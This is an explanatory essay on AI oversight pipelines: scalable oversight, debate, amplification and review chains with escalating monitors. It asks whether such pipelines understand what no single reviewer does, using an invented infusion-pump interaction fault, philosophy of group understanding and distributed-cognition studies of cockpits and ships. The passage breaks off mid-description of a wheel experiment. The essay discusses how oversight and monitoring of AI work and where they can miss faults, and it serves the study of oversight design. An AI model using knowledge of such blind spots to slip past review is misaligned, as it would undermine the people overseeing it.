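# Whether oversight pipelines understand what no individual overseer understands

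## What is an oversight pipeline, and what would count as understanding?

An oversight pipeline is an arrangement of people, AI systems and rules for judging something an AI has made, such as a computer program or a scientific report. A small pipeline might consist of one programmer, one AI model that looks for bugs, and a rule that the programmer reads whatever the model flags. A large one can have hundreds of members, most of whom see only a fragment of the work. AI safety researchers design these pipelines because they expect AI systems to produce more and more work that no single person can check. If a pipeline approves work that none of its members could have judged alone, it is not obvious whether anybody, or anything, understood that work.

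### Why overseers need help

Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of their outputs. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes how human judgment becomes less adequate as tasks get harder. A person can demonstrate some tasks herself, such as classifying an image. She cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge the result. On harder tasks, she cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, because the answer is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale". Its examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network.

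Length alone can make an AI's output hard to verify. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of an AI-written contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, can also act faster than a person can review. Some agents combine several models, with one planning, one executing and one evaluating, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that the interaction between these roles can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output.

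Scalable oversight covers methods of supervising AI systems on work the supervisors could not do or check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) seeks supervision that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance. Most proposals use AI to help check AI. In the contract example, a second AI searches for flaws and points to a few suspicious lines, and the lawyer, who still has not read the contract, judges only whether those lines defeat the client's purpose.

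### Four ways of dividing the work

Task decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks whose answers combine into an answer to the whole. If a subtask is still too hard, it is split again, until every subtask is one a human could reliably oversee (*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, 2026). Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking in general can be done in small, self-contained pieces, each by someone with little context. Ought's research project *Factored Cognition* set out to explore this hypothesis with contributors "who don't know the big picture". How far the hypothesis holds is unclear. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still treats which tasks decompose usefully as an open question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that some subtasks will need judgment on which experts disagree, though splitting still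 helps if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole.

Amplification makes a stronger overseer by letting one person or model delegate subquestions to many copies or assistants. In Ought's thought experiment, you have fifteen minutes to answer a question about an unfamiliar field of physics, but you can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who have fifteen minutes each. Each copy can then delegate to 100 copies of its own. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the assistants are copies of an AI model. For example, a person comparing two designs for a transit system asks the copies about costs, usefulness and risks, then weighs their answers. The model trains on the combined result, which gives the person better assistants in the next round. Training doesn't preserve the tree of subquestions, and the finished model may reach its answers by a different route. HCH, short for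 "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealized limit of this process, an unlimited tree of people who each answer a question by consulting further copies of the same arrangement. Such a tree could play perfect chess by searching every line of play (Harth, 2020, *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*), and presumably nobody in it would have to be good at chess.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where to go on vacation, in which Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and the judge has to settle only the point where it stops. That path is evidence about the whole tree,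 provided both debaters are strong and it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

A review chain is a sequence of human or AI reviewers, each passing a verdict or summary to the next. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of course material on AI safety, describes a research chain in which each assistant works for fifteen minutes, spending the last five writing a summary from which the next assistant continues. Other chains pass on only the doubtful cases. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) describes lightweight monitors that screen every output and escalate the worrying ones to more capable or more costly supervisors. In both kinds of chain, the people at the end see what earlier reviewers chose to pass on.

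### Correct, trustworthy, understood

"The pipeline worked" can mean at least three things. Suppose an AI draws up the timetable for a large conference and claims it has no clashes.

The timetable may be correct, with no speaker scheduled in two rooms at once, regardless of how, or whether, anyone checked it. A reviewer who approves every timetable without reading it will sometimes approve a correct one.

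The approval may also be good evidence that the timetable is correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), the source of the example, defines this precisely. It calls a review certified when the review accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ, with δ and γ fixed in advance. One way to meet this standard is to check requirements picked at random. If the timetable breaks one requirement in ten, thirty independent and careful checks will all miss the problem only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). If it breaks just one of a thousand requirements, the same thirty checks will miss it about 97% of the time, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many requirements a fault would break.

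Finally, somebody may understand the timetable. The organizer who ran thirty checks might not know why the keynote is at four, or what would have to move if a room flooded. Understanding a design also doesn't mean the design is correct, since an engineer can understand a bridge design well enough to see exactly why it will collapse.

Scalable oversight mostly aims at good evidence. Bowman and colleagues speak of "justified confidence", and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) requires a mechanism to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets a more demanding target, which is feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect. Read literally, this target requires verdicts as good as those of someone who understood the reasons,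 but it does not require the human to understand them. Whether a pipeline can deliver such verdicts with no understanding anywhere in it is a much harder question than the definition suggests.

### Four signs of understanding

Someone can know that the dishwasher has broken down and still have no idea how to repair it. The entry on social epistemology in OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, uses this case to distinguish knowledge from understanding. Understanding requires seeing how things are connected. *The Value of Understanding* (Grimm, 2011) traces this idea to the Greeks, for whom the intellectual good was to grasp how the parts of the world are systematically related. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares a novice driver, who knows to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, with a mechanic. The mechanic can predict which repair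 will work because she knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid has to circulate, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow.

Understanding a thing means grasping how its parts depend on one another. Strevens (2024) argues that possessing a correct explanation is not enough, and a pipeline with a correct explanation somewhere in its files may still not grasp it.

Nobody can observe a grasp directly, so one has to go by signs. Track records are a poor substitute, according to Queloz and Beckmann, because two people with the same record can differ in how they would handle a new case. They suggest asking for an explanation, posing a counterfactual or setting a hard problem. For judging pipelines, four signs are useful:

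1. Explaining the thing, including how its parts combine to produce the result.
2. Passing a what-if test, which asks what would happen if some feature of the thing were changed.
3. Finding an interaction fault, a flaw that lies in how parts work together, so that each part passes its own review. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) sets a related requirement for debugging: the engineer may need to localise a fault and justify the repair from logs and tests.
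4. Putting the explanation to use when a decision is due. People often fail at this. Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026), in *Getting the Picture*, note that someone deciding whether to refinance a mortgage may hold every relevant fact and still not see what follows.

None of these signs is conclusive. Some people understand a subject but explain it badly, and language models write fluent explanations that, as Zhang and colleagues point out, don't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. What-if tests and interaction faults seem harder to handle without understanding, at least when nobody can copy the answer from a document. The last sign is the most open to dispute, since a person who sees the problem a day late has arguably still understood it. But pipelines exist to make decisions, and they can't use understanding that comes after the decision is made.

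### The infusion pump

In an invented case, a hospital has an AI rewrite the software for an infusion pump, a bedside machine that delivers a drug into a patient's vein. The hospital assigns one reviewer to check the dose calculation, one to check the alarms and one to check the clock. Every part meets its specification, all three reviewers approve, and the hospital starts using the software on its wards.

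A pump is giving a patient 4 mg of a painkiller every hour, on the hour. It delivers the 02:00 dose. At 02:10 a technician notices that the pump's clock is fifteen minutes fast and sets it back to 01:55. Five minutes later the clock reads 02:00 again and the pump delivers another 4 mg, so the patient receives a double dose within fifteen minutes. The calculation is correct, since 4 mg is the dose for 02:00, and the clock keeps accurate time after being reset. The alarm stays silent because it sounds only when a single dose exceeds 5 mg.

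So the software is faulty, and the three approvals were not evidence that it was free of faults. Zhang and colleagues count a check as evidence only if it has some known chance of exposing a fault that is present. None of these three checks could have exposed a fault that appears only when the parts run together.

Each reviewer does well on her own part. The dose reviewer can explain how the software arrives at 4 mg, and what the amount would be if the doctor prescribed half as much. The clock reviewer can explain how the time display works, and knows that after a reset the clock continues from the new time. The alarm reviewer could say, if asked, that two 4 mg doses fifteen minutes apart would not trigger an alarm. But the dose reviewer works from a specification that takes the time as given, the clock reviewer doesn't know that doses depend on her clock, and nobody has asked the alarm reviewer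 about repeated doses. None of them can say what a reset does to the patient. None finds the interaction fault or has an explanation of the whole pump to inform the decision on release.

Whether the three do any better as a group depends on how they work together. If the hospital just collects three signatures, they show none of the four signs of understanding the pump as a whole. The double dose is distributed knowledge, which means it follows from what the members of the group know between them, whether or not anyone has put that knowledge together. In this case, no one has put it together.

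Suppose instead that they meet before the release, and someone asks what happens if a nurse changes the time during an infusion. The clock reviewer describes the reset, the dose reviewer realizes that the 02:00 dose will fall due again, and the alarm reviewer adds that no alarm will sound. Within a minute they have found the fault, and they can explain it and answer other what-if questions, such as whether setting the clock forward would skip a dose. Because they also stop the release, they show all four signs. If they had met a day after the release, they would have shown only the first three, and the patient would still have received the double dose.

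A third version, with no meeting, is harder to classify. A coordinating program sends each reviewer a narrow question, combines the replies by fixed rules, and blocks the release, giving a correct account of the double dose that no person has yet read. The clock reviewer answered a question about clocks without knowing why it mattered, and the other reviewers did the same in their own areas. This is close to the goal of factored cognition.

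One can say that this pipeline understands the pump. It produced the explanation and found the fault in time. If it can also answer new what-if questions, the only thing that seems to be missing is a single mind in which it all happens. People already talk this way about companies. OECS gives the example of a company whose machines are so complicated that no individual understands exactly how every part works, though the company knows how they work and can produce them.

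One can also say that the pipeline does not understand. The reviewers understand their parts, and the program moves answers around. On this view, understanding is something a mind does, so nobody will understand the double dose until a person reads the account and sees why it happens. The disagreement is partly about what a group is and partly about whether the program could handle a question its designers never planned for.

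The remaining answer is that the pipeline does not need to understand. The hospital wants pumps that deliver the right dose and good reason to believe that they do. A simulator that ran the software through thousands of nights with random clock resets would catch the double dose by adding up the milligrams, even if nobody could explain the result. One objection is that somebody first had to think of varying the clock, and it is not clear that anyone would have without already understanding a good deal about the pump.

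## Can a group understand what none of its members understands?

When the coordinating program blocked the release of the infusion pump, a correct account of the double dose was in a file that nobody had opened. If anything understood the double dose at that moment, it was the whole system of reviewers, rules and program. The best-known argument against this kind of understanding is John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man alone in a room.

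### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but he follows the rulebook to choose which symbols to pass out in response to those that come in, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending in a story and questions about it. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands nothing of the story. A computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it wouldn't understand the story either.

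Some AI researchers answered with what Searle calls the systems reply. They agreed that the man understands nothing, but said he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. They claimed that the system as a whole understands the story.

Searle responds by having the man memorize everything and do all the work in his head, so he can leave the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so neither does the system. A defender might say that the man now has two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that only the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the other just follows one squiggle with another. He adds that his stomach also processes information under some description, and that anyone who credits the system with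 understanding will struggle to deny it to the stomach.

The memorizing step assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing inside him does. Cole (1984), as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, casts doubt on this by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that together they understand English, since none of them does, but they would be wrong. This makes the man's ignorance weaker evidence than it first seems that the room doesn't understand Chinese, though it doesn't show that the room does.

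Anatoly Dneprov's 1961 story "The Game", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is closer to an oversight pipeline. In it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbors. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

Unlike these students or the man in the room, the pump reviewers know what their own pieces are about. Suppose we apply Searle's memorizing test to them by having a nurse memorize the three reviewers' replies and the program's rules. The replies are in plain English, so she would almost certainly see that the patient will get two doses. She would then understand the fault, even though memorizing leaves Searle's man as ignorant as before. The test doesn't settle whether anything understood the fault before she did.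 It also couldn't be carried out with ten thousand replies instead of three, because no nurse could memorize them all.

### Counting heads

In *Group Understanding*, Boyd (2021) calls an account deflationary if it holds that a group understands something exactly when all or most of its members do. On an inflationary account, the group's understanding does not depend solely on whether its members understand. Boyd assumes that understanding a fact requires at least representing the fact and the reasons for it, getting them right, and grasping how the reasons support the fact.

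Boyd finds two problems with judging a group's understanding by how many of its members understand. In his first example, two historians each partly understand why Rome fell. One attributes the fall to barbarian invasions and the other to corruption, and each rejects the other's explanation, although either cause would have been enough. Each historian can explain the fall, but the pair can't because they would never agree on an explanation. The group therefore has no understanding of why Rome fell, even though both members have some.

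The other problem is whether to count votes on each cause or on the full explanation. Boyd's example is schematic, but it could involve a fire that needed both a faulty wire and a blocked vent. One investigator accepts only the wire as a cause, another accepts only the vent, and a third accepts both. If they vote on each cause separately, both causes win two to one, and the group has the full explanation. If they vote on the full explanation, it loses two to one. It isn't obvious which vote a deflationist should prefer.

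The inflationary account has its own difficulty. It must explain what it means for a group to grasp something that no member grasps. Boyd starts from physical grasping. Four friends can hold a rope and pull a man out of a river, though none of them could hold it alone. By analogy, he proposes that a group grasps a fact when it represents the fact and the reasons for it, and its members rely on one another. Each member must recognize that they are contributing to a shared goal and could not reach it alone. In a large laboratory, teams can rely on one another in this way.

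Boyd illustrates the idea with two garages. At Dependable Autobody, specialists in areas such as brakes and alignment pass each car along and trust one another's work. At Dysfunctional Autobody, equally skilled specialists distrust one another and keep rechecking one another's work. A car comes in with a noise caused by an interaction fault between its brakes and alignment. Both garages get rid of the noise, but Boyd thinks only the first could explain it, because its mechanics talk to each other.

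A skeptic can say that a group like this only *produces* understanding, which individuals then possess. Boyd replies that no mechanic at Dependable Autobody understands how to fix a whole car, so the understanding must belong to the group. That seems too quick, because someone who doubts that groups understand anything can say that each mechanic understands a part, they work well together, and there is no further understanding to attribute to anyone. Boyd favors the inflationary account but considers the debate unsettled.

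On his account, the pump reviewers who only sign their forms look a lot like the mechanics at Dependable Autobody. Each knows that colleagues are checking the other parts, trusts them, and couldn't review the whole pump alone. They rely on one another but still miss the fault, because they never talk and so have no representation of the double dose. Trust may even make things worse, because the suspicious mechanics at the other garage, who keep looking into each other's work, might be more likely to notice that the clock controls the dose.

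The three reviewers who meet do find the fault, but within a minute each of them understands it. We can describe that case just by counting the individuals who understand. So although the meeting is the best outcome for the patient, it isn't an example of a group understanding what none of its members understands.

The remaining case is the coordinating program, where the clock reviewer didn't know that she was helping to explain an overdose. On Boyd's account, it may be enough that she knew she was helping to review a pump. If it isn't, factored cognition has a problem, because it keeps contributors from seeing the whole task and so removes the awareness that his account requires.

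### Teachers who reject what they teach

Malfatti (2022), in *Understanding phenomena*, argues that a group can understand a phenomenon that none of its members understands. On her view, people understand the world through theories, models, maps and similar devices. To understand a phenomenon, a person must reasonably endorse a device that can provide accurate information about it and be able to reason with that device. Endorsing a theory means taking it, in light of the evidence, to be good enough for finding out what is true. Accepting a theory requires less, since someone can accept astrology for an evening to entertain dinner guests without endorsing it.

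Malfatti first considers a panel of experts who disagree about the nature of COVID-19 and settle on the theory that all of them rank second, which turns out to be right. None of the experts endorses this theory, so none of them understands the disease, but the panel has committed itself to the correct account. She is not satisfied with this example, because the panel may have accepted the theory only to reach a decision, and it was lucky to be right, since another voting procedure would have produced another theory.

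Malfatti's main example is a group of science teachers who run an information desk about climate change at their school. They study the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and can answer any question a student asks. Privately, all of them deny that humans are warming the planet, but they agree that the group should follow the scientific community because they want their students to trust science. Malfatti argues that the group understands climate change because it endorses the theory, and that its members don't understand it because they only accept the theory.

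One can object that the group endorses the theory very easily. For Malfatti, endorsing a theory requires that it fit with what one already thinks, and the teachers' group meets this condition trivially because it has no other views. A group formed last week could endorse almost any well-supported theory on those terms.

For oversight, the bigger limitation is that every teacher can explain the theory but doesn't believe it. The pump reviewers are in the opposite position, since they would readily believe an account of the double dose but don't have one. Malfatti addresses this gap in an endnote. She says one could change the example so that the group can do things with the theory that no teacher can do alone, and also that a single collective requirement may be enough to make understanding collective. The second reply is fair as philosophy, but it doesn't help a hospital whose reviewers can't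 follow the whole pump. Under the first reply, whether the group understands depends on what it is able to do.

### Judging by abilities

Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, defines understanding solely by ability, so that someone understands a thing if they have sufficient abilities appropriate to it. He argues that private mental states can't be the standard, because nobody can inspect another person's mind. And if an extremely competent person turned out to have unusual mental states, we would change our view of which states count rather than deny that the person understood. A single correct answer isn't enough, since people can memorize answers. The relevant abilities include answering what-if questions, drawing analogies, and correcting course after a setback.

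That leaves the question of whose abilities they are, which Delarivière approaches by imagining groups that all do well on the same demanding exam. In the Composite Class, his unconvincing case of group understanding, people chosen at random each add their own answers to one exam paper. Some are experts, so some answers are excellent. But the paper doesn't read like the work of one mind, and nothing is gained by treating the class as a single thinker.

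His convincing case is the Expert Planet, where every inhabitant plays the role of one neuron, so that the planet as a whole works exactly like an expert's brain and body. It fills in a giant exam with giant hands. If we treat the planet as one thinker with beliefs and aims, we can predict its behavior as well as a human expert's. He admits the case is ludicrous, but anyone who denies that the planet understands has to name a relevant difference between it and the expert.

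Between these cases is the Summative Class, which writes down whatever all or most of its members agree on. Treating this class as a single thinker is useful, but only as shorthand, because its answers map so simply onto what its members think. The same is largely true of a group that averages its members' answers. If one member thinks that 3 + 2 is 4 and another thinks it is 6, the group answers 5. Neither member believes this, but the averaging explains it without a group mind. For Delarivière, the group itself understands only when no such simple mapping exists. He leaves open whether any real group qualifies.

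On this view, the hospital that collects three signatures is a Composite Class. The coordinating program comes closer to understanding, but how close depends on how many situations it can handle. If its rules only cover clock resets, it is like a student who has memorized one answer, but if it can also work out what happens after a power cut or a change of drug, it starts to have the abilities of someone who understands the pump.

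Even then, "the pipeline understands" may be shorthand, because an engineer could trace the account of the double dose back to three replies and a few rules for combining them. Designers generally want to be able to trace a pipeline's verdict back to its sources, but the easier that is, the weaker the case that the pipeline itself understands anything. The Expert Planet understands in its own right partly because no one could follow how it does so.

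### What "available" requires

Group knowledge is easier to explain than group understanding, and Habgood-Coote gives an account of it in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*. In one of his examples, the members of a rowing club host a party, and each stays in one room all night and remembers everyone who comes in. No member knows the full guest list, but between them they do, and it is natural to say that the club knows who came. He also draws on a survey in which 116 people read about a space agency whose specialists each knew how to make one part of a shuttle. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents' average agreement was 6.48 that the agency knew how to build the shuttle and 3.10 that any member did. The survey measured only how people talk about knowledge, and they may have been speaking loosely.

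On his account, a group knows the answer to a question if it meets four conditions:

1. Some members know partial answers to the question, or answers to its subquestions.
2. Those answers combine into an answer to the whole question.
3. The combined answer is available for the group to act on.
4. It is available *because* the members know the parts.

When a group is trying to do something, one of the subquestions is how to put the parts together. A group of specialists who could each make one piece of a shuttle, but none of whom knew the order of assembly, would not know how to build it.

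In another of Habgood-Coote's examples, scouts divide up a bike path, each finds no litter on one stretch, and together they know that the path is clean. Their answers can be safely combined because any litter has to lie on one of the stretches. The hospital's three approvals can't be combined this way, because a fault in how the parts interact lies in no single part. To get an answer about the whole pump, someone has to combine facts about how the parts behave, and "no fault found" doesn't describe how a part behaves.

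The availability condition exists because of cases like a string quartet whose first violinist has learned both violin parts while the second violinist has learned neither. Between them, the players know all the music, but they can't perform it live. Habgood-Coote calls an answer available if the group is disposed to act on it in the relevant tasks, under normal conditions and when working in accordance with its constitution.

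Whether the hospital knows about the double dose depends heavily on the last clause. If the hospital's procedure is to collect three signatures, then following it perfectly still leads to the release of a faulty pump. Information about the double dose is not available to the hospital, so the hospital doesn't know about it. But suppose the rules require the reviewers to meet, and they skipped the meeting. If the hospital had worked as it should, it would have acted on what its reviewers knew, so one could say that it knew about the double dose and released the pump anyway.

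Habgood-Coote seems willing to accept something like this. He cites a former US national security advisor's remark after the September 11 attacks that the FBI "didn't know what it did know", and he counts what its staff knew between them as collective knowledge, even though the Bureau had failed to put it together. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of his condition. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, make a properly functioning structure central to whether a group knows something, which fits the pump case better. For oversight, "available" should mean that the pieces will in fact reach the decision in time, which a meeting that exists only in the rulebook does not ensure.

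Knowledge of this kind can also come without understanding. *On Behalf of Knowledge-First Collective Epistemology* (Simion, Carter and Kelp, 2022) describes a case by Kallestrup in which scientists send their results to an administrator who simply joins them together. The administrator reliably produces a correct result but doesn't understand it, and the scientists don't know what it is. This arrangement resembles a review chain. One might say that the group knows the result, but it is hard to find anyone or anything that understands it.

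### The case for individuals only

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, considered scientific results whose evidence no single person possesses. Either people can know such results "vicariously", by trusting colleagues who have evidence they lack, or the community knows them and no one person does. A skeptic about group understanding can accept the first option, which requires only that people have good reasons to trust one another. Hardwig found the second more palatable because it preserves the old idea that a knower must understand what is known and possess the evidence for it. De Ridder likewise argues that scientific knowledge is collective when scientists depend on one another so strongly that only the collective meets the standard of justification.

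Vicarious knowledge is a fair description of what a hospital manager has when she approves a pump because she trusts her reviewers. She has some reason to trust the result and doesn't claim to understand it. But her reasons can only be as good as theirs, and none of the reviewers had reasons for approving the whole pump, so she couldn't get that knowledge from any of them.

The philosopher of science Ronald Giere took a position in between. A laboratory can be a distributed cognitive system, in which people and instruments together produce what none of them could alone, but it doesn't follow that the laboratory is a distributed knower. On this view, the coordinating program and the reviewers worked out the double dose between them, and nobody knew about it until somebody read the file.

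Robert Rupert, whose objection Delarivière discusses, gives a reason for stopping there. If individuals' states of mind and some physical structures fully explain what a group does, a group state of mind explains nothing further. This seems right for the pump, where the explanation takes three replies and a few rules. Delarivière answers that lower-level explanations can become useless, as when someone tries to recount the plot of a film pixel by pixel. For a pipeline with tens of thousands of subquestions, the only practical option may be to talk about what the pipeline as a whole has worked out.

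A more radical view is that only a mind can grasp anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's later work ties understanding closely to consciousness. If grasping the double dose means having the experience of seeing why it happens, then a pipeline grasps nothing unless it is conscious. Leibniz had an earlier version of this idea. He imagined enlarging a thinking machine to the size of a mill, where a visitor walking through would see parts pushing on one another but no thoughts.

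But a visitor to an enlarged brain wouldn't see a thought either. Searle says that brains have causal powers that produce understanding and that running a program isn't enough to supply them. He takes this to be an empirical fact about brains, but he doesn't explain which powers produce understanding. The experience of understanding is also a poor guide to whether someone understands, since overconfident people have it too. These objections don't refute the view that only minds grasp, but they do mean it rests mostly on how absurd the alternative seems, and Cole's neurons would find it just as absurd that we understand.

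### What decides the pump case

On all of these accounts, a group can understand something only if its parts are linked. In the pump case, if the program asked the three reviewers its questions but never combined their replies, nothing would link the clock to the dose, so the pipeline would have no understanding of the double dose.

Now suppose the program combines the replies, but only by rules that someone wrote for clock resets. The pipeline correctly identifies the double dose and acts on it, so Habgood-Coote can say that it knows. But it can't answer a doctor who asks what happens when a power cut sets the clock to midnight. For Delarivière, at least, an ability that doesn't extend to new questions like this one is too narrow to count as understanding.

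If the program can also handle the power cut, by thinking up new questions for the reviewers and working out what their replies imply, the understanding may belong to the program rather than the group. In a variation on the rope example, Boyd imagines that one of the friends is a bodybuilder who could have pulled the man out alone, while the others hold on for show. In that case, only the bodybuilder has the grasp. A capable AI coordinator differs from the bodybuilder because it needs the reviewers' replies, but once it has them, it may be the one member that can explain the whole pump. If it can, and if AI systems can understand anything, then one member understands the pump, and this is no longer a case of a group understanding what none of its members does. The AI coordinator's own work may then need overseeing.

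Only someone who thinks understanding requires a conscious mind will still say that nothing has understood the pump until a person reads the file. The hospital can test for links by planting an interaction fault, and for range by asking new what-if questions. It has no such test for a mind that grasps the whole, because Searle designed his room so that nobody outside could tell whether the person inside understood Chinese.

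## How do crews and chains of people succeed at what no member could explain?

Researchers have observed real groups doing mental work that no single member does. The field that studies them, distributed cognition, treats thinking and remembering as things that people do together, with the help of their tools. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, argue that a process can be cognitive even if it happens between several people, and that happening in a brain isn't enough to make a process cognitive. Researchers can observe much of a group's process directly, on dials and cards and in speech, whereas they have to infer what goes on inside a head. The observations below don't depend on settling the previous section's dispute about whether such a system also *knows* anything.

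### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist with a pilot's certificate, observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit. His paper *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* examines one small task aboard the MD-80, a mid-sized jet. An airliner's wings suit fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends slats and flaps, movable surfaces on the front and rear edges of the wing that add lift. Each setting has a minimum safe speed. Below that speed, the plane is too close to a stall, in which the wing loses its lift and the plane drops. The minimum speeds depend on the plane's weight, so they differ from flight to flight. Extending the surfaces at high speed puts heavy loads on them, so the crew has to match the setting to the speed fairly precisely.

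About half an hour before landing, the pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight from a display. Suppose it is 121,600 pounds. She turns to the card for 122,000 pounds in a booklet. It gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees. She puts the card where both pilots can see it, reads the speeds aloud, and slides four small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the edge of her airspeed dial. The flying pilot repeats the numbers and sets the bugs on his own dial.

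After that, the pilots hardly need the numbers. As the plane slows, the needle swings toward the first bug and the flying pilot calls for the slats. The other pilot checks that the speed is right and moves a lever to the label that matches his words. They do the same for each later setting. On the final approach, an orange bug marks the target speed. At 500 feet, the other pilot calls something like "plus four, seven down", which means they are 4 knots too fast and descending at 700 feet per minute. The flying pilot can hear this while looking elsewhere.

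She also has to speak up whenever the speed is more than 5 knots off target. She could do the subtraction, but the base of the orange bug is about 10 knots wide, so she only has to see whether the needle points at any part of it. Nobody planned for the base to be used this way. An engineer told Hutchins that the specifications for a similar instrument on a Boeing jet don't even include the width of the base. The designers drew it to be easy to find and to never hide more than one large tick mark.

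The pilots and their equipment have now produced the right speeds for this weight, stored them for half an hour and used them at the right moments. The pilots did no arithmetic to get the speeds, because the card lists them for each weight. They may remember some of the speeds, but they can land safely without doing so, and an interruption is more likely to make a busy pilot forget a speed than to change a bug's setting. Hutchins therefore objects to calling the bugs a memory aid. He thinks the bugs don't improve the pilots' memories, and that the cockpit as a whole does the remembering.

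The arrangement is also very redundant. The speeds are on the card, on both dials and, to some extent, in both pilots' memories. The card also shows the weight and usually sits a few inches below the weight display, so a pilot who picked the wrong card has a good chance of noticing. Before landing, each pilot compares the bugs on one dial with those on the other and with the card. These checks are good at catching slips in reading and copying. They would do much less about a faulty weight display, because all the copies would agree on the wrong speeds. To catch that error, the crew would have to notice that the speeds looked odd for a plane that felt this heavy.

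The pilots might well notice, because they know what the task is for. Either one could say what would happen if the slats stayed in at 160 knots, so both would pass a what-if test on the procedure. They don't memorize the exact numbers or the engineering calculations behind them. The cockpit is therefore a good example of a group remembering what no member has to remember, but a much weaker example of a group succeeding at something no member could explain.

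The designers of later cockpits may have understood the round airspeed dial less well than the pilots who used it. Hollan and colleagues report that the major manufacturers replaced it with a digital strip. Pilots rarely think of their speed as a number. They look at where the needle is relative to markers called bugs, and the strip removed the features that let them do this. Boeing's newest cockpit at the time went back to a copy of the old dial, drawn on a screen. The original dial had worked well for years even though its makers couldn't fully explain why, and their incomplete understanding only mattered once the design was changed.

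### Catching mistakes aboard ship

Hutchins also studied the teams that navigate large naval vessels near land. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins report that these teams made a surprising number of mistakes but caught and corrected virtually all of them within the team, so the finished work showed little sign of them.

Geometry explains part of this. Team members sight a landmark and report its direction, which gives a line on the chart that the ship must be on. Two lines are enough to fix a position, but if one is wrong, they still cross, in the wrong place. So the team always plots three. The three lines form a small triangle, and a bad reading makes the triangle bigger.

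It also helps that crew members know one another's jobs. Junior sailors start by taking readings and later move up to plotting them, so the person who receives a number has usually produced such numbers and knows how they go wrong. People overhear their colleagues' mistakes and correct them. Some ships add an evaluator, who does no calculations but checks whether the results fit the physical world. The drawback is that the evaluator could otherwise be sharing the work, which might prevent some of the mistakes. Under a heavy workload, people make more mistakes and have less attention to spare for other people's.

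The sailors who take the readings know what the readings are for, but they are the least able to catch errors. They often treat a direction as just three digits on a scale, and they pass on mistakes they would recognize if they thought about where the landmark was. This part of the team most resembles factored cognition, and it works because someone further along understands the overall situation.

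*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a stronger case of success without explanation. A ship entering a harbor lost an important piece of navigational equipment. After a chaotic search for another way to work, the team settled into a new division of labor that looked, in retrospect, as if a good designer had planned it. The members planned some of it, but much of it arose as each person adjusted to their own immediate demands. Hutchins argues that the organization discovered the solution before any of the participants did.

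For a while, at least, the team was doing something effective that none of its members could have described, though they may have understood the routine soon after it was running. "Discovered" is arguably a generous word for a routine that people fell into. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, concludes more generally that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from the members alone. These aren't always improvements, and his computer simulations suggested that more communication can sometimes make a group perform worse.

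Sailors and pilots have years of training, so it is hard to tell how much of their success depends on understanding. An experiment with students and an unfamiliar wheel let researchers measure success and understanding separately.

### Faster wheels, same understanding

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment they had run in Lille, France. They built a wheel that rolls down a sloping track one meter long. The wheel has four spokes, each carrying a weight that can sit in any of 12 positions, which allows 20,736 arrangements (12⁴). Two things determine the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if its center of mass is above the axle and toward the downhill side. These two conflict, because shifting the center of mass means moving some weight outward. One of the best arrangements has three weights close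 to the axle and the top one slightly further out.

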